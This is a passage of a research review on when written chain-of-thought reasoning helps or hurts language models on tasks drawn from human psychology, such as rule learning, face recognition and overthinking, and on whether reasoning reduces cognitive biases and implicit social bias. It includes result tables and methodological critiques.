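Liu and colleagues think the human effect did not appear in models because models have no experience of moving things. People who imagined tilting the glasses could draw on such experience, and reasoning in words interfered with this. A model that answers directly does not imagine a tilt, so chain of thought has no comparable process to disrupt.

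### Choosing an apartment

Dijksterhuis (2004), in *Think Different*, expected conscious thought to lead to poor choices when a decision involves many facts, because people can consciously handle only a little information at a time. Participants read 48 statements about four apartments, seeing each statement for four seconds. Some then thought about the choice, while others did an unrelated task. The distracted participants made better choices.

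Liu and colleagues created 300 choices at three levels of difficulty. Each choice was between four apartments, and each apartment was described by 80 features. GPT-4o rated every feature from −5 to 5 for its effect on an average tenant, and the apartment with the highest average rating counted as the best. In the hardest choices, the best apartment's average was 0.1 to 0.3 points above the next best.

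| Choices | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 47% → 45% | 35% → 50% | 50% → 62% | 42% → 6% |
| Medium | 57% → 56% | 57% → 58% | 62% → 72% | 44% → 5% |
| Easiest | 80% → 87% | 72% → 84% | 81% → 95% | 43% → 20% |

Chain of thought clearly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it helped Claude 3 Opus on two of the three levels. It made little difference to GPT-4o except on the easiest choices. Llama's scores fell sharply because it often reasoned without giving an answer. Picking at random would have been right 25% of the time.

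The models had a far easier task than people. They could reread every statement, and the prompt told them the list would include how much the tenant liked or disliked each quality. With chain of thought, they could therefore try to add up the ratings. People had to remember what they had read and decide how much each fact mattered. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and considered hiding some statements from the models to imitate forgetting, but could not be sure that this would work like human memory.

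### Did the adaptations remove the effect?

The mixed results could come from differences between people and models, or from Liu and colleagues' changes to the tasks. They suggest that an agent with a limited memory might choose worse apartments after deliberating, as people do. They tried several prompts for each task but could not try every reasonable one.

This explanation is most convincing for the apartment task, where people are thought to fail because they run short of memory, and the models had no such shortage. It is less convincing as a general account, because the models could also reread everything in the grammar, face and vehicle tasks, and chain of thought still made them perform worse.

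The same doubts apply to the three tasks on which people and models both did worse. In the original experiments, the people who did better described a sport, did an unrelated task or thought aloud without explaining, none of which closely matches a model answering directly. The results show that prompting for more verbal reasoning can hurt both people and models, but the two comparisons are too different to show that it hurts them in the same way.

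### Fifty results from six tasks

Liu and colleagues argue that looking for tasks on which thinking harms people is an efficient way to find tasks on which chain of thought harms models. Their six tasks produced 50 comparisons between direct answering and chain of thought. To test the claim, they checked how often chain of thought does harm on other tasks, using 378 such comparisons from a survey by Sprague and colleagues that covered mathematics, common sense and many other subjects.

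They then used bootstrapping, which meant drawing 50 of the 378 results at random, allowing repeats, and calculating the average change in accuracy. They did this 100,000 times, and none of the averages was as unfavourable to chain of thought as the average of Liu and colleagues' 50 results. In a second test, they counted losses of any size. Only 11 of the 100,000 random samples contained at least as many losses as Liu and colleagues' results.

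This shows that the 50 results would be extraordinary if they were independent draws from the same pool as the other 378. But they are not independent, because they come from only six tasks:

| Task | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 9 |
| Faces | 6 |
| Labels with exceptions | 3 |
| Contradictions | 15 |
| Tilting glasses | 5 |
| Apartments | 12 |

If written reasoning lowers performance on a task, it will probably do so for most models. Testing a ninth model on the grammars therefore adds little evidence about whether written reasoning will also lower performance on the next task from psychology. The same problem arises when a battery runs five items 200 times each and counts the results as 1,000 observations.

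Counting tasks instead of results gives a much less certain answer. Three of the six tasks produced clear losses. Suppose that chain of thought lowers accuracy on a quarter of all tasks. The probability that six tasks chosen at random would include at least three of these is

1 − (0.75⁶ + 6 × 0.25 × 0.75⁵ + 15 × 0.25² × 0.75⁴) ≈ 0.17

A result that would happen by chance 17% of the time is not surprising. If chain of thought lowered accuracy on only a tenth of tasks, the probability would be under 2%, and finding three such tasks out of six would be fairly strong evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how common such tasks are, and treating every model's result as a separate observation cannot establish that.

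The average of the 50 results is also less bad than the bootstrap suggests. Liu and colleagues give the accuracy with and without chain of thought for 47 of them. The average change across these is a loss of only 0.3 percentage points, because large gains on contradictions almost cancel out the losses elsewhere. Without Llama's three apartment scores, which fell mainly because it failed to answer, the average is a gain of 1.9 points. The other three of the 50 results, from the vehicle task, would lower the average somewhat.

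Such a small average can still look extreme in the bootstrap because chain of thought improves accuracy on many tasks in the larger pool. The test therefore supports the claim that chain of thought helps less than usual on these six tasks more strongly than the claim that it generally lowers accuracy on them. Liu and colleagues measured the losses on grammars, faces and vehicles directly, so those losses do not depend on the bootstrap.

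A more informative test would use many more tasks from psychology and count each one once. It would also include tasks on which thinking helps people, adapted in the same way. If chain of thought harmed models equally often on both kinds of task, the human results would not help predict where it harms models.

### No reruns on newer models

Liu and colleagues presented the study at a machine-learning conference in 2025 and released all six datasets. No one seems to have published a rerun of the six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether current models still lose accuracy on any of them.

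The 2024 results may be a poor guide because most of them come from fairly short reasoning. A limit of 1,000 tokens leaves little room to compare a string with 15 examples letter by letter, and newer reasoning models can write many times as much. But o1-preview was already a reasoning model, and it did little better than chance on the grammars. Ideally, researchers would rerun the tests on models whose reasoning can be switched off, so that they could compare each model's results with and without it. For models that always reason, they could vary the number of reasoning tokens instead.

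## Why written reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks

Liu and colleagues found tasks on which written reasoning makes models less accurate, but comparing scores with and without it cannot show why. The reasoning might contain mistakes, or its length alone might lower accuracy. Researchers later tried to separate these causes by changing one part of the process at a time.

### Finding a rule from examples

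Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on a kind of in-context learning in which the model sees inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, then must give the output for a new input. In one problem, the list 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 becomes 41, 0, 89, and 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 becomes 53, 73, because the rule is to keep everything after the first 0. One version of each prompt asked for only the answer, and the other asked for reasoning first. Both versions used the same examples, which included no reasoning.

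The problems came from nine datasets. The table shows the models' average accuracy on each.

| Dataset | What the rule does | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Changes a grid of symbols | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | Changes a small grid | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | Changes a single row | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | Completes a row of abstract symbols | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| List Functions | Changes a list of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% |
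| SCAN | Turns commands into actions | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | Turns nonsense words into other nonsense words | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| COGS | Turns sentences into an artificial language | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | Translates and reorders English words | 37.7% | 34.2% |

Overall, direct answering scored 5.1 percentage points higher than chain of thought. Chain of thought scored about 25%, so this is a relative improvement of 20.4%. A more elaborate reasoning prompt, which told the model to imagine three experts discussing the problem, scored 9.6 points lower than direct answering.

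Chain of thought improved accuracy in only 16 of the 142 model-dataset pairings. Those pairings are not independent, and three of the datasets are versions of the same puzzle. But average accuracy fell on all nine datasets, so the loss does not depend on one unusual task. The loss also can't be due to rules that words cannot express, because Zheng and colleagues chose only problems whose rules people can state exactly.

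### Distance between the examples and the answer

With chain of thought, a model typically writes 150 to 500 tokens between reading the examples and giving its answer. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this distance weakens the influence of the examples. To test this, they had six models write 150 to 1,200 tokens of filler instead of reasoning before they answered. The models either recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, or counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400.

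Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. The one exception was counting down on COGS, where models often refused to write out the longer lists. Text before the answer can therefore lower accuracy even if it contains no mistaken reasoning. But on MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so something about the reasoning itself must also have lowered their accuracy.

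In another test, Zheng and colleagues kept the reasoning but moved it before the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer. Each model first wrote a chain of thought for a problem, and GPT-4o-mini deleted the final answer from it. The model then read the remaining reasoning, followed by the examples, and answered directly. Accuracy was well above that of ordinary chain of thought, but still below that of direct answering without any reasoning in the prompt.

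This improvement is weaker evidence about distance than it seems, because deleting the final answer also removed any wrong conclusion the model might have repeated. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have needed to delete only the conclusions and leave the reasoning after the examples.

Results from a reasoning model also suggest that distance is not the main problem. On MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote more than 2,000 tokens and averaged 26.8% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, wrote only about 500 tokens with chain of thought and averaged 12.8%. If distance were the main cause, R1 should have done worse than V3. The two models differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance, but it suggests that better reasoning can make up for the extra distance. Even so, R1 scored only slightly higher than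 V3 did when answering directly (26.5%).

### Wrong rules and right answers

To solve one of these problems by reasoning, a model has to find the rule and then apply it. Zheng and colleagues tested the two steps separately, using six models on List Functions and MiniSCAN. In the first test, the models had to state the rule from the examples. In the second, they received the correct rule and had to apply it to the new input. The models were worse at finding rules than at applying them.

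Zheng and colleagues then counted the problems on which a model succeeded at both steps. For List Functions, the share was close to the accuracy of chain of thought, which is what one would expect if the models solved the problems by finding the rule and applying it. For MiniSCAN, both steps succeeded in only 5.32% of cases, but chain of thought gave the right answer in 16.65%. The difference is

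16.65 − 5.32 = 11.33 percentage points

or about 68% of the correct answers. If those answers had all required a correct rule, chain of thought should have scored about 5%.

The true share may be lower than 68%. Zheng and colleagues ran the two steps separately from the chain-of-thought test, so a model could have missed a rule in one run and found it in the other. A flawed rule can also give the right answer for a particular input. But a threefold gap is hard to explain if models always answer by applying the rule they wrote down.

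In one case, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the wrong rule but still gave the correct answer. The correct rule was to keep everything after the first 0, and the new list was 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. Llama wrote that the rule was to keep each number smaller than the one before it, with a special step for zeros. It also wrote a program for this rule, which would have produced 89, 21, 53, 40. Its final answer was instead 53, 40, 93.

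Zheng and colleagues conclude that models using chain of thought also pick up the pattern implicitly, as they do when answering directly, and that this sometimes produces the right answer even when the stated rule is wrong. They also examined the problems that chain of thought had solved. Cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering also succeeded were more common than cases where the rule was right but direct answering failed, by a factor of 7.5 on List Functions and 3.6 on MiniSCAN. This supports their explanation, although success in a separate run is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model while it reasons.

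On this account, chain of thought adds a poor guess at the rule and weakens the implicit learning that would often have given the right answer. On the artificial grammars, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that every example had seven letters, which fits this account.

### Artificial languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model, on three experiments from research on how people learn artificial languages. o3-mini showed no general disadvantage, although reasoning models might be worse at implicit learning in general if stating rules interferes with it.

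In the first experiment, the models read stories containing nine invented nouns. Some formed the plural with *-ka* and the others had irregular endings. The models then had to form the plurals of new nouns.

| Who answered | Used *-ka* after 5 regular and 4 irregular nouns | Used *-ka* after 3 regular and 6 irregular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
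| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% |

Here the reasoning model, o3-mini, was much closer to adults. When asked about the pattern afterwards, it identified *-ka* as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs, while GPT-4o never did. These percentages don't measure accuracy, since an invented noun has no correct plural, but they show that o3-mini behaved like an adult learner even though it could often state the rule.

The second experiment had the opposite result. In its artificial language, certain marker words come before certain other words. For example, *alt* can come before *deech*, and *erd* before *hift*, but not the other way round. After reading 24 sentences, GPT-4o and o3-mini judged 96 more, half of them grammatical. Both rejected all the ungrammatical ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical ones, so roughly 80% of its judgments were correct. o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, so only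 about half of its judgments were correct.

In many runs, o3-mini's written explanation described comparing each sentence with the 24 it had read and rejecting any that did not match exactly. People, by contrast, quickly learned the word order but had trouble learning which markers went with which words. They improved with practice when the markers were frequent, whereas neither model improved. In the third experiment, on artificial syntax, both models behaved similarly to people.

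The comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways and Ma and Xu did not switch reasoning on and off within one model. But o3-mini failed in the second experiment because it did not generalise at all, which shows that a reasoning model can do badly without settling on an overly simple rule.

### When reasoning models think for longer

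Reasoning models generally do better on difficult problems when they write more. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for exceptions. They wrote simple questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of computer code.

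The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for different amounts, for example by giving the model a budget of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

In tests with reasoning budgets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on questions with irrelevant probabilities fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. On questions with irrelevant code, it fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable on the probability questions and improved on the code questions. The models often identified the simple answer while reasoning, but then returned to the irrelevant material and tried to use it.

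DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest drop, from 70% to 30% on questions with five irrelevant statements, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. That result is harder to interpret because a confused model may write more, so the long reasoning could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. The same problem affects a broader finding in a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning than right ones. The results with set reasoning budgets are better evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

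Longer reasoning also caused errors when models had to predict students' grades without examples. It led them to abandon sensible expectations and rely on features that seemed plausible but predicted grades poorly. Adding a few examples to the prompt mostly corrected this. When Gema and colleagues worded the counting question like a famous paradox, o3 did better with more irrelevant statements, perhaps because the statements made the paradox harder to recognise.

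These questions are atypical because Gema and colleagues designed them to find failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer.

Longer reasoning can also fail because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model has to keep track of an exact arrangement through a series of moves. They propose that the error rate rises with each step, because the model's attention to earlier results becomes more diffuse. In their formula, the probability of making no mistake in m steps is at most

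exp(−m·e − g·m(m + 1)/2)

where e is the initial error rate and g is how much it rises per step. With e = 0.02 and g = 0.001, the limit is 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30. GPT-4o solved 78% and 34% of puzzles of those lengths. The close match is unsurprising, because Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to such results. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the limit for 30 steps would be 55%.

This account applies only to tasks that require exact tracking. Its evidence compares long puzzles with short ones, so it does not show that more reasoning would lower accuracy on the same puzzle. It cannot explain the errors about the apple and the orange, because counting two fruits takes only one step.

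### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three theory-of-mind tests. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Results were mixed on HiToM, whose hardest questions ask where character A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks an object is.

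o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on the other two tests. Forcing Qwen3-8B to answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning lowers accuracy on complex social problems because there are few intermediate results to check, so the model can move away from an initially correct answer.

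However, the experiments also limited output to 2,048 tokens for models that allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Some answers may therefore have counted as wrong because the limit cut them off. This would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B early helped, since a model that has to answer at 1,500 tokens never reaches the limit. Rerunning the test with a much higher limit would show how much of the accuracy loss remains.

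Gong and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models look for reasons to pick one of the listed options instead of working out the answer. When they removed the options from HiToM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell slightly. But removing the options may also have shortened R1's reasoning, so that fewer of its answers were cut off.

Asking DeepSeek-V3 for a chain of thought raised its HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%, so some reasoning helped. If the losses at greater length are real, the best amount of reasoning is between none and the maximum.

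### Little harm on easy questions

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *OptimalThinkingBench* that long reasoning on easy questions is often wasteful but rarely harmful. They wrote 1,327 simple questions in 72 subjects, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is, and tested each of five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|
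| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.2 |

The larger models answered about 96% of the benchmark's easy questions correctly without reasoning, so they had little room to improve. Writing out their reasoning did not make them less accurate, although their scores had plenty of room to fall. The added length of written reasoning therefore does not by itself lower accuracy on every task.

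Aggarwal and colleagues found individual cases in which reasoning led to a wrong answer. Asked which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, one model considered the ozone layer but answered "stratosphere" after reasoning that the ozone layer is only part of it. Their averages show either that such cases were too rare to affect accuracy much, or that reasoning corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

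The result does not contradict the accuracy losses that Zheng, Gema and their colleagues found. Aggarwal and colleagues kept only questions that another model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, and none of these questions required finding a hidden rule. They also tested difficult problems, on which reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 14% to 52%. However, they had selected these problems because reasoning helped another model solve them.

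Tasks that require facts a model does not know may be a separate case. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge.

Some losses also depend on how developers train a model to reason. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning sharply reduced the accuracy of a model that answers questions about sound. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers, the model became more accurate as its reasoning got longer, up to a point. At least in that model, reasoning in words did not have to lower accuracy.

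### Which human causes do models share?

The models' failures most closely match those of people who settle on a rule that is too simple, as in the experiment with the Dax and Kez vehicles. GPT-4o seemed to do the same on its version of the task. Zheng and colleagues also found that models often state a wrong rule, which lowers their accuracy.

A wrong rule can be more complicated than the correct one, as Llama's rule about falling numbers was. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how simple the models' wrong rules were. People may state a bad rule because they prefer broad explanations, while a model may do so because it is poor at finding rules of any kind. Researchers could test which explanation fits models by checking whether the models' wrong rules are usually simpler than the correct ones.

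The results for artificial grammars in people and models match only partly. In people, a spoken rule seems to displace a feeling for which letters go together. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar conflict in models, between the rule a model writes down and the pattern it has picked up from the examples. But some of the models' loss of accuracy may come from the distance between the examples and the answer, since reciting sonnets was enough to lower it. This effect of distance has no obvious human counterpart. No group of students went straight to the test, so describing a sport may also have lowered their accuracy, but describing the grammar lowered it more.

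Distraction by irrelevant statements does not match any of the six human tasks either. The closest task is the choice between apartments, where people seem to consider too few facts. Claude Opus 4 did the opposite on the question about the apple and the orange, where it tried to use every fact in the prompt.

Models and people both did worse on faces after describing them, but the cause in models remains unknown. None of these experiments tested whether the models failed because words leave out visual detail. Zheng and colleagues' filler test could help identify the cause by comparing the effect of describing a face with that of reciting a sonnet. If both lowered a model's accuracy equally, the loss would have little to do with what words can express. If only the description lowered it, the explanation given for people would become much more plausible for models.

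## Whether more reasoning reduces cognitive biases

According to dual-process theory, deliberation should reduce people's biases. If written reasoning has the same effect in language models, their biases should shrink as they reason for longer. The most direct test, by Kraishan, found no such decline. Other recent experiments found that reasoning reduced social stereotyping in some models, and that reasoning models choose between gambles more consistently than ordinary ones.

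### Four pairs of models

Kraishan took 30 vignettes from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias (discounting evidence against one's own view) and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing decision because one made it oneself).

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a model that answered without reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, this was the same model with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always reason, so they were compared with DeepSeek-V3 and an ordinary version of Qwen3. Differences within those two pairs could come from training as well as from reasoning.

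The reasoning models answered with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, ten times for each version of each vignette. Kraishan excluded R1's and Qwen3's answers at the zero-token limit because both models had reasoned anyway.

### Requested and actual reasoning

A ceiling is only a request, so Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens each model used. The table shows the averages.

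| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within every token limit and never came close to the higher ones. GPT-5.1 accepts only a general effort level, and the service that relayed Kraishan's requests seems to have converted all three nonzero limits to the same level. R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limit, and when it was 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

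The amount of reasoning GPT-5.1 did hardly changed when the ceiling rose eightfold, so the lack of change in its biases doesn't show that more reasoning has no effect on them.

Other ways of controlling reasoning have the same problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to keep to a target length on school mathematics problems. The model used 433 tokens when the target was 256, and 735 when it was 1,024. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied the effort setting of Claude Opus 5 on a set of forced choices. The model reasoned in none of 720 responses at low or medium effort, and in only 24 of 720 at high effort.

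### No decline in the size of the biases

For the main comparison, Kraishan measured the size of each bias, regardless of direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average than the models they were compared with. If reasoning had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 16% of the time (p = .157), so the result is not good evidence that reasoning makes biases worse.

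The result limits how much reasoning could have helped. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074. The comparators in three of the four families scored between 0.24 and 0.29, so even the most favourable end of the interval, −0.010, would be a reduction of about 4% in those families.

Kraishan also tested whether bias fell as the number of reasoning tokens rose, by estimating how much the score changed with each doubling. For Claude, it rose by 0.0029. Going from no reasoning to 620 tokens would therefore change the score by

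0.0029 × log₂(620 + 1) ≈ 0.027

That is about a quarter of one option on an 11-option scale, and it was not significantly different from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose significantly, by 0.0084 per doubling, but its reasoning had only two levels, none and about 117 tokens. R1 showed no reliable trend. Qwen3's bias fell by an estimated 0.066 per doubling in one analysis and rose slightly in another, and neither change was significant. The estimated fall would be substantial if real, so longer reasoning might still help Qwen3.

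Reasoning length varied less than the token ceilings suggest. Claude averaged 437 and 620 tokens, the second only about 40% higher than the first, so its trend mostly reflects the difference between no reasoning and some. R1 and Qwen3 covered a wider range, up to about 3,400 tokens, but they set the length themselves, so a confusing vignette could have affected both the length and the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning do not remove these biases, but weak evidence about much longer reasoning.

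### Six biases, five items each

The table shows the signed scores averaged over all the models. A positive score should mean a shift in the human direction. The p-values account for Kraishan testing six biases at once. The last column shows the average scores from Malberg and colleagues, who used a different formula, so only the signs are comparable.

| Bias | Kraishan | 95% interval | p | Malberg and colleagues |
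|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 | +0.39 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 | +0.41 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 | +0.33 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 | +0.15 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 | +0.07 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 | +0.11 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment had negative averages in all seven models, but five items are too few to show that this would hold for other vignettes. All seven models answered the same items, so a peculiarity of the items or the scoring could shift all their results in the same direction. This weakens Kraishan's argument that the choice of items alone would not make seven models agree.

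Anchoring moved the models' answers by about 16 percentage points, and the effect was as large at the highest level of reasoning as with no reasoning. This counts against the prediction from resource-rational analysis that models should anchor less because extra thinking takes them little effort.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found only mild anchoring in reasoning models. The models' reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where anchoring was mild, and the paper's interpretation is that other information dilutes the anchor's effect. Kraishan's results do not suggest that mentioning the anchor strengthens its effect, since an instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five items, though the average reduction was only 0.015 and not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

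### Are the reversed biases real?

Malberg and colleagues measured positive values for all five biases that Kraishan measured as negative. The two studies subtract the answers in opposite orders, so the negative signs may be a mistake if Kraishan did not reverse the factor k to match.

The framing items show how large the effect of such a mistake could be. The control version describes something by a positive percentage and the treatment version by the matching negative one, so people give a lower rating in the treatment version. In the formula of Malberg and colleagues, k has to be +1 for this to count as human-like. Suppose a model's rating falls from 5 to 3 on the seven-point scale. With k still at +1, Kraishan's formula gives

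(3 − 5) / (7 − 1) ≈ −0.33

This is almost exactly Kraishan's average for framing. What looks like a reversed bias may therefore be an ordinary framing effect of two points.

A sign error would not affect the comparisons of bias size, but it would change the meaning of another result. Kraishan found that the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative with more reasoning, and took this as a move away from human behaviour. If the signs are wrong, the change could be a move towards human behaviour.

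If the reversals are real, they could be overcorrections. Hagendorff and colleagues found that human-like errors largely disappeared between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Kraishan suggests that training on people's preferences has since pushed models past the neutral point. If so, base models, which lack this training, should not show the reversals, but Kraishan did not test any.

For loss aversion, Kraishan also suggests that the models may simply be calculating expected value, the average payoff of each option. In these vignettes, the gamble is worth more on average than the sure amount only if λ, the possible win divided by the possible loss, is above 3. The battery also allows lower values, so a model that calculated correctly could take the gamble on some items and the sure amount on others. That might explain why results differed so much across the five items. Comparing each item's score with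 its λ would test this. Expected value cannot explain a reversed framing effect, because the framing items involve no gamble.

The loss-aversion items also complicate the main comparison. The two versions of each item differ only in the order of the options, and the test measures whether a model consistently prefers the sure amount. A model that always chose the option with the higher expected value would get an extreme score, which counts as a large bias when the sign is ignored. If reasoning makes choices more consistent, these items could make reasoning models look more biased than they are. Repeating the comparison without these items would show how much they affect the result.

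Results can also depend on small details of an item. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on two versions of a framing problem. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option by 34 percentage points in the original version, the same direction expected in people, but lowered it by 11 points in an edited version. The paper used only five framing items, so a few like the edited one could change the average considerably.

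Kraishan's result, even if correct, would not show how the models handle the disease problem, because the items test attribute framing, in which a single thing is described positively or negatively. The disease problem tests risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate effects.

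### Choices between gambles

Reasoning models seem to choose between gambles differently from conversational models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. The correlation with this rule was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. But the conversational models did not closely resemble people either, as the highest correlation between any leading model and people was 0.42.

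This may explain part of the conflict with Bini and colleagues, who found mostly human-like preferences in large models. They tested chat models from 2022 to 2024 and had the models choose before explaining. They also asked about a sure $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000, which have the same expected value, so a model could calculate correctly and still choose either.

Two other experiments suggest that models usually resolve such ties by choosing the sure option. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the choices of nine models largely followed expected value and showed little consistent loss aversion. When the sure amount and the gamble were worth the same, most models took the sure amount. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that o3 and GPT-4o always did so when they had to choose, with no framing effect. Choosing the sure option is not an error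 when both options are worth the same. Some of Bini and colleagues' models erred by switching to the gamble when the same outcomes were described as losses.

Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models were consistent between gains and losses, but their measure would miss the usual human pattern. They calculated consistency as

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of responses that choose a particular gamble. A model gets a perfect score if it always chooses one gamble when the amounts are gains and always chooses the other when they are losses. That is correct for a model that follows expected value, since the better gamble becomes the worse one when its payoffs turn into losses. But someone who takes the safer option for gains and the riskier one for losses also gets a perfect score. This may be why people seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational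 models did.

The differences between the two kinds of model may also be due more to training than to the amount of reasoning. Most conversational models moved closer to expected value when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, but often moved away again when asked for a mathematical one. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning mattered most. All these results come from variations on just three pairs of gambles.

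*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because it tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. It reports that reasoning made the models' choices more rational. Without reasoning, their choices often hardly changed when one option became much more valuable than the other.

### Implicit social bias

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested stereotypes that models express indirectly. Their test is based on the Implicit Association Test, which uses people's reaction times to measure how closely they associate social groups with other ideas. In the version for models, the prompt contains a mixed list of words about careers and families, and the model has to attach a name such as Ben or Julia to each. The score is

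share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If a model assigns five of seven career words to Ben and four of seven family words to Julia, it scores 5/7 + 4/7 − 1 ≈ 0.29. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype completely, 0 means it showed no stereotype, and −1 means it completely reversed the stereotype. Apsel and Jones ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

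| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The clearest evidence that reasoning can reduce this bias comes from Claude, because Apsel and Jones tested the same model with reasoning on and off. Gemini's score hardly changed in the same test, so reasoning is not enough by itself. o3 scored lower than GPT-4.1, but other differences between the two models could partly explain the gap.

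Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken associations of every kind. Liu and colleagues had found that chain of thought makes models worse at implicit statistical learning, and one theory holds that people's implicit biases come from the same kind of learning. Apsel and Jones tested this with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words. "Restore", for example, often appears with "peace" and "health", and "cause" with "damage" and "illness". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with positive words and words like "cause" with negative ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this.

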